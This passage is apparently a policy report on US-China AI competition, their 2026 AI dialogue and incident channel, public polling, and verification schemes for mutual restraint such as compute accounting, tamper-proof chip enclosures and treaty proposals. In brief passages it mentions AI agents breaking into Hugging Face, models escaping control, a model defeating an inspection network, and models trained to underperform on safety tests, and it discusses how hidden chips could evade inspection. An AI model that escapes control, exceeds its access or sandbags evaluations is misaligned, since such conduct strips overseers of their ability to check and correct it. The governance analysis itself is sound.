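A government can slow down every AI developer in its country at once, which no company can do to its competitors. The American and Chinese governments' plans, budgets and agreements give some idea of whether they want to. Officials speak to voters, investors and rivals at the same time, so their words are weaker evidence than choices that require them to give something up.

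### American policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put AGI first among its recommendations, asking Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI, with long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies. The commission can only advise, and Congress did not take up the idea. In its defence act for 2026, Congress instead required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

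President Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan would loosen regulation, speed up permits for data centres and power plants, sell American AI to allies and enforce chip controls more strictly. It would also have the government test frontier models for national-security risks and invest in biosecurity. The plan describes winning as leading an industry, which is a much smaller goal than lasting control over other countries.

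Trump was still talking about winning when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. He posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Berkowitz reports that Trump cares mainly about beating China in the AI race. On another occasion he said the United States was already far ahead, according to Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*. If that is true, the country can be more cautious than it could in a close race.

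Federal spending on AI appears to be well below the scale of the Manhattan Project. At its peak, that project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in a year, a share that would be about $120 billion today. Segal puts federal non-defence AI research in 2025 at $3.3 billion, less than 3 percent of that. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Trump's Genesis Mission, which he ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, connects the national laboratories' computers and data to speed up science, not to build AGI.

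Private investment in AI is on the right scale, at $285.9 billion in the United States in one year by Stanford's count. The government helps companies spend it faster. Trump said his administration was taking two or three weeks to approve the power plants that technology companies build for themselves. The administration is racing, because it wants to speed up AI to stay ahead and resists safeguards that might slow it down. But companies choose the goal and could change it without a vote in Congress.

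### Chinese policy

China's long-term plan, the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan) of 2017, aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. It sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets fit Jeffrey Ding's view that spreading a technology widely is important.

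Chinese documents do mention AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, told officials to value the development of *通用人工智能* and guard against its risks. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, including an ordinary chatbot. American analysts who always translate it as "AGI" will therefore find much more evidence of a race than those who don't.

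Chinese state spending is harder to measure because local governments and state banks do much of it. A national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Bank of America estimated that all government investment in AI would reach about 400 billion yuan that year. This is not far below the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, 0.4 percent, which for China would be roughly 560 billion yuan. But the money goes to chips, data centres and many competing local projects, so it resembles China's support for electric cars more than a single secret laboratory.

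Beijing's proposals for governing AI give a large role to the United Nations. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), called the UN the main channel for AI governance and said China would also keep talking to Washington. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should discuss rules that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China would gain influence from a UN system because developing countries have most of the votes there. The proposals may be sincere, but they would require little of Beijing, since none of them limits Chinese models.

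### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AI and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. This is plausible, because companies, ministries and local governments in China want different things. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to pursue AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, when the company was investing 380 billion yuan over three years in AI and cloud computing. Ministries set targets for AI adoption, and local governments want factories and tax revenue.

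China's approach to American chips is the conduct that fits worst with a sprint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, although they could buy them with a licence, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would want every H200 it could get, whereas one planning for a decade might accept slower progress now to protect Huawei. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Bessent was defending American chip policy at the time and Chinese companies had also been renting chips abroad.

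China could have a secret project to build superintelligence. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed state can keep a project secret for years, and Chinese officials face fewer questions from journalists and legislators than American officials do. But it would need a very large number of advanced chips, which China lacks. Based on public evidence, Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones, and the state is helping them but has not made superintelligence its own goal.

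### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has long argued that talk of an AI race could help start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Rhetoric alone can do harm because it makes caution look like weakness and discourages cooperation with the supposed enemy. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence that China is seeking decisive superiority through AGI, and that Americans could prompt China to seek it by assuming it already does.

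The mathematical models show how this might work. In the example based on the work of Abraham and colleagues, when racing adds a danger of 20, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will too. Suppose Beijing is 70 percent confident that Washington will hold back, but a year of American speeches about winning lowers that to 50 percent. Beijing then speeds up, although neither the technology nor the danger has changed, and American officials can cite Beijing's acceleration as proof that they were right.

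CNAS advises Washington to rehearse, in a simulation, how it might block a Chinese AGI project and when it would step in. Washington has good reasons to think this through, but a Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to attack.

American rhetoric can explain only part of what Beijing does. China adopted its 2017 plan seven years before the commission called for a Manhattan Project, and Beijing can see American data centres and chip controls however Washington describes them. Race rhetoric and chip controls also became more common at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. A change of language in Washington would probably reassure Beijing only if policy changed too.

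Chinese officials rarely talk about winning. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state outlet China Economic Net, urges both countries to drop zero-sum thinking and warns that technology barriers raise costs for everyone. Wang Yi went further after the September visit, saying that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Applied to AI, this would rule out seeking a decisive strategic advantage. But Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, and a country that is behind gives up little by renouncing an advantage it doesn't have.

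### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. It quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, as saying that Beijing naturally views American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Biden and Xi still agreed in Peru that November that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting.

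At their summit in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Fudan University welcomed the summit for moving AI into a more pragmatic discussion of strategy.

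Bessent was to lead the American side at the first talks, planned for mid-September. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they would be the first official talks devoted entirely to AI in Trump's second term. China's commerce ministry later described them as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials who already meet about tariffs can arrange AI talks quickly, but a quarrel over trade could interrupt the talks on safety.

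Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. The two governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

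Neither government explained what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a broader rule in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the two sides should discuss in November. It said both governments should be told immediately about any model that escaped or went out of control. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents would count under that rule, but perhaps not under the American proposal.

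The article listed three tasks for the two sides in November: agree on what makes a risk "major"; decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one; and let more countries take part. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that dialogue must not drift towards global governance, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about risk, but they disagree about whether the talks should lead to common rules.

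### Shenzhen and after

On November 10 Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This was more specific than anything in the September texts. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

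The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive blocs. She did not threaten to call off the summit, which suggests that holding it mattered more to both governments than making a point about chips.

After the meeting on November 19, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's term for AI. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

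| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the talks | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel between the two countries | The same |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to do so | Not among the eight outcomes |
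| Human control, November | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The September texts agree on all practical points. The difference in November is more serious, because a state can't hold its rival to a promise the rival hasn't published. In 2024 Washington could cite China's own statement about nuclear weapons, but on military AI it can cite only Bessent's interview.

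Bessent also described the promise in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision and then that no "major" operation should begin without a human. The first version would cover an air-defence system that has seconds to fire, while the second would let AI choose every target once a general had started the war. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who approves 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the Iran war, with about 86 seconds for each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

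None of these statements is legally binding. They include no limits on models or chips, no inspections and no penalties for breaking a promise. The firmest commitments are to talk again and to open a channel, so mutual restraint has not yet begun. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and he saw no conflict between competing and keeping humans in charge of military operations.

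By early December, there was no public sign that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin on November 24, still described it as set for that month. It proposed, much as Bessent had, that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen. But the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed the September session within days, so two weeks of silence suggest that the round either was delayed or produced nothing either side wanted to announce.

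The talks have so far continued despite the new chip limits. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those limits and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Other powers

The United States and China both signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

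On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham is starting with the easiest point, since human control is the one principle that both Xi and Bessent have endorsed. It will be harder to get agreement on independent checks because Washington wants the G20 to leave AI alone.

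The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it applies to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. The Act could slow American and Chinese companies by the same amount, and no promise between Washington and Beijing does that yet. But the Act doesn't cover military uses, and a company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it for research at home.

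The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the Secretary-General called for a global system of governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) cites that summer's meetings as evidence that Washington and Beijing were moving further apart on AI governance. Russia has little part in these efforts. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia lacks the chips and companies to compete for the lead.

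### What researchers and the public think

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite. Pew Research Center, Gallup and the AI Policy Institute have polled Americans. Gallup, in the World Risk Poll it conducted for a British charity, and the polling company Ipsos asked the same questions in China and many other countries.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
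|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Which pace of AI progress over five years would make you most optimistic about humanity's future? | Slower 35%, current 27%, faster 38% |
| Pew, 2024 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts | What effect will AI have on the United States over the next 20 years? | Positive: adults 17%, experts 56% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first? | Careful: 75% of both Democrats and Republicans |
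| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9% |
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | 154,195 people in 142 countries | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? | Mostly harm: China 9%, North America 47% |
| Ipsos, 2024 | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | Do products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: China 83%, United States 39% |

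AI researchers are about evenly divided on whether AI progress should be faster or slower, although the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some presumably think that the cures and wealth from faster progress would be worth the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it.

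The American public much more clearly favours caution, but the wording of the questions matters. Gallup's question did not mention China, so people may have answered without thinking of a rival. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, did ask about being the first country, but it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Gallup's result is more convincing because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to compete hard with China. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded the project.

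Chinese respondents are far more hopeful about AI, but that does not mean they want to race. Neither international survey included questions about superintelligence or competition with the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Some people may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Few pollsters have asked the Chinese public directly about slowing down together with the United States, and polls on that question would be more useful than another measure of optimism.

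Trump's opposition to new guardrails conflicts with what most Americans tell pollsters. It may not lose him many votes, since people can favour safety rules and still vote on prices or immigration. A serious accident could quickly make AI safety matter more to American voters. In China, policy would change only if the party's leaders were themselves worried.

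## Whether mutual restraint could be made credible

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to any limit that the other side could check. Researchers have designed ways to check such limits, and ways for a leading state to reassure its rivals without such limits. Most of these ideas have not been put into practice, so the evidence is largely expert judgement about what would work.

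### The dead zone and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector might need to see a model's code, its training data and how its owner uses it to find out whether it plans deliveries for a retailer or for an army. That could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so a government might prefer an unlimited race to an inspection.

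Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem because nuclear work happens at a few specialized sites. A visit to a power plant reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could not work for general-purpose models. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead examines the agency's methods one at a time. That approach seems better because counting and sealing equipment might work for AI chips even if the agency as a whole is a poor template.

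Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground. They did this to protect the missiles, but it also made the two easy for inspectors to tell apart.

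An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would create such differences on purpose. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make it keep a readable record of its decisions. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

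A state could cheat by leaving the watermark off a military system, because the lack of a watermark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe concede that the cartel could work only if secret advantages were small and brief, and if reaching AGI first did not let a state eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore suits a world in which AI gradually improves ordinary weapons. It would do little to slow a race to superintelligence, because its members could develop AI as fast as they liked.

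### Checking known data centres

Engineers hope to escape the dead zone by having machines do the inspecting and report only whether the owner obeyed the rules. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) test this idea under unfavourable assumptions: developers can spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and rules must cover even secret military uses. They still conclude that states, which cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, could do so after about five years of serious work. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because few armed forces would let a rival examine their drones.

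*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computing is what its owner says it is and confirming that nobody is doing undeclared computing. In one method for the first task, the owner declares every job its chips ran, and inspectors rerun parts of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. Inspectors also use power meters to estimate the data centre's total computing, which the declared jobs must add up to.

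The count of operations would have to be very precise. Suppose a data centre performs 10^26 operations in a few months. An error of 1 percent could hide 10^24 operations, the most that one draft treaty would allow for any new training run. The method would work much better with a looser limit.

| Tool | What it could detect | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and other intelligence | Large data centres and power projects | Small sites, and what a known site computes | In use |
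| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Could start soon |
| Chip registers and inspections | New chips that go missing after manufacture | Chips sold before the register began | Needs an agreement |
| Power meters and rerun jobs | Undeclared work at a known site | Hidden sites and small discrepancies | Needs research |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared job | Hidden sites | Needs research and new devices |
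| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Chips without the features | Partly in use, but not secure enough |

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent layers: chip features, cable taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each independently had an even chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch about 98 percent of violations. Only the last three are close to ready, and together they would catch 88 percent. But a government that frightened its staff into silence could defeat both whistleblower schemes and interviews. Counting those two as one layer lowers the figure to 75 percent.

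Verification that relies on people to reveal violations will probably become less useful as AI improves. A secret laboratory with 500 researchers has 500 people who might reveal it. If AI agents did most of the research, a few trusted people might be able to run the laboratory.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, for verifying how AI chips are used. It seals a chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all data and instructions must pass. This "guarantee processor" can sign statements about what the chip has done. Processors in thousands of devices can combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the code. If anyone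 opens the enclosure, the device erases its signing keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The device could enforce rules as well as check compliance. It could block the training of models beyond an agreed size, or require several governments to approve a very large training run. It might also stop working unless its software was updated every three months. That would let governments change the rules quickly, but whoever controlled the updates could shut down another country's AI. In *Part III* of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a basic set of rules that chips could fall back on if governments disagreed.

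China would hardly trust a processor designed in California, nor would the United States trust one from Shenzhen. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest putting a processor from each side in every device and locking the device if their results differ. Alternatively, each side could design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them secure.

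Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If n devices are compromised, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^n

If inspectors sample one device in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one compromised device is about 10 percent when 100 are compromised, 63 percent when 1,000 are, and 99 percent when 5,000 are. A secret training run would need thousands of compromised chips, so inspectors would probably catch it. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a finished model, and inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling it. Cameras and staff checks would help, but the system would still be better at enforcing limits on training than at protecting secrets, and AI is in the dead zone because states fear losing their secrets.

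Some of the device's parts already exist, including commercial AI chips that keep data encrypted, and Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible. However, a full version could take several years, and early ones might be less secure. Counting operations also wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. The device could run safety tests during training, but a developer might train the model to do badly on them.

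### Hidden chips and better algorithms

None of these devices can report on a chip that inspectors don't know about. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find and recommend tracking the chips instead.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a large training run could be hard to detect from its power use. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw around 14 megawatts, no more than some factories use. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. If the chips were split among 100 buildings, those in each building would use less power than a large supermarket. Training across so many buildings would be slower today, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will largely solve that problem.

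Advanced chips are relatively easy to track because only a few factories make them. Inspectors could register each chip when it was made and later check that it was where its owner said. They would have more trouble accounting for chips that countries already own. If a country had two million and inspectors found 99 percent of them, the remaining 20,000 could fill two sites of 10,000 each.

Better algorithms weaken a limit on computing even if nobody cheats. If software efficiency keeps doubling about every six months, as it has recently, the computing needed to train a given model will fall by about three-quarters each year. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking took only about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so another year of progress could bring a similar model close to a limit of 10^24. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research too. The second option would be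 far more intrusive, and much harder to check because people can develop ideas with very few chips.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

A state that expected to win the race could also try to convince its rivals that they had nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. Any state can promise restraint, so the paper looks for signals that would require the United States to give something up.

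| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect rivals' sovereignty, which would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Keeping AI chips in another country, which could seize them |

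Mobilising troops or maintaining a base can show that a state is willing to fight, but taking on burdens of this kind is a much weaker sign that it is peaceful. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gladly accept the same burdens to avoid being attacked first, since it would gain even more from the delay than a peaceful government would.

A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint works only if it is larger than the reward. If dominance were worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 20 would still leave it 80 better off, and its rivals would know that. AI could also shrink the penalty relative to the economy. Suppose the United States gave a neutral country $1 trillion, about 3 percent of U.S. yearly output, to hold as a guarantee. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, that sum would be only about a quarter of 1 percent of yearly output. Intentions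 can also change, because a new president might want something different, or the same president might find great power tempting.

Chips would make a better guarantee than money. The United States could keep using them remotely, so it could leave them abroad indefinitely, and the host could destroy them if Washington broke its word. An aggressive government would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

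Patell and Guest also consider weapons that their owner could not use to attack first, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. But the rival would have to be sure that the United States had no ordinary missiles in reserve, which brings back the problem of inspection.

Mutual restraint is easier to make credible if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. Together, these give a 6 percent risk of destruction. If Beijing thought a preventive war would remove that risk but be a tenth as bad as destruction, it would attack only if the risk were above 10 percent. Raising the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to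 70 percent would bring the risk to 10.5 percent, enough for Beijing to attack.

Modest measures might be enough to prevent a war. Patell and Guest suggest requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike, appointing officials with a record of caution, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave. None of these would reassure a government already certain that the United States was hostile and would win.

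### Four proposals

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The treaty would also ban research that led towards superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

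At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so the cap would support the ban well. But the same chips could reach 10^22 in about a week, so monitoring would depend on small users being honest. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research, and AI has since taken on a growing share of that research. Models still allowed under the treaty could help a secret project.

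Shared limits would let development continue under common rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing a new model before its wide release to see whether it would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Governments could also cap the size of training runs and raise the cap as safety research advanced. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust. Shared limits would preserve more of AI's benefits than a halt, but inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, and both would often run on the same chips.

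Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes limiting attacks rather than development. Both countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If such a moment did come, the temptation to break the promise would be strongest when keeping it mattered most.

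The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller needs no agreement. The United States would protect its AI industry and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that resilience is also a way to compete. These measures would be useful in almost any future except one in which developers lost control of a superintelligence, which might overcome any defence.

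| Proposal | Who gains | Who must trust whom | What happens if one side cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Everyone, if superintelligence can't yet be made safe; the United States gives up the most | Each state must trust inspectors to find hidden chips and research | The coalition imposes sanctions and, if necessary, disrupts the project |
| Shared limits | Both leaders, which keep most of AI's economic benefits | Each must trust the inspection hardware and the tests | The other resumes racing, or the hardware stops the cheater's chips |
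| Mazarr's plan | Both, if progress is gradual | Each must trust the other not to attack | The victim relies on its resilience and retaliates |
| Rideout | Mainly the state that prepares | Neither has to trust the other | There is no agreement to break, but a sudden rival lead would test the defences |

### The case that an agreement would fail

A sceptic can accept that inspections would usually work and still expect an agreement to collapse. If superintelligence brought lasting dominance, a government would need to cheat successfully only once to gain it. If a secret project had a 5 percent chance of succeeding each year, the chance of success within ten years would be about 40 percent. Each government would know this and have a reason to start its own secret project as insurance.

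Timing strengthens the sceptic's case, because the best inspection tools need about five years of work, while many experts expect AGI within ten years and some much sooner. Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable AI might defeat the inspection systems. This is already a practical concern, given GPT-6 Astra's success against the Zero Energy test network. The United States also has the most to give up, and its government opposes common global rules.

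Supporters of an agreement can answer that the alternative is worse. A 40 percent chance of a secret superintelligence within ten years is alarming, but without an agreement several companies would try to build one openly, and probably sooner. A cheater would also start with only the chips it had hidden, perhaps 20,000, while other countries could return millions to use once they discovered the project. Other countries would lose this advantage if the cheater found a much better algorithm or if nobody discovered the project in time.

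Governments would not have to wait for perfect hardware. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages and giving inspectors continuous physical access to data centres from the start. Such access would expose more secrets than a flexHEG would, but governments might accept that if they were frightened enough, and a halt would at least leave them fewer new secrets to protect. A state that expected to lose control of superintelligence would also have little reason to cheat, though this helps only if both governments believe they would lose control.

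Political opposition could weaken suddenly. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to quick international cooperation, some of it between rivals. After an AI disaster, governments might want inspections within months, but that would be possible only if engineers had already built and tested the equipment. Companies and government safety institutes could start trials at a few data centres now and invite skilled hackers to try to cheat. The trials would require no treaty and would show whether five years is a realistic estimate.
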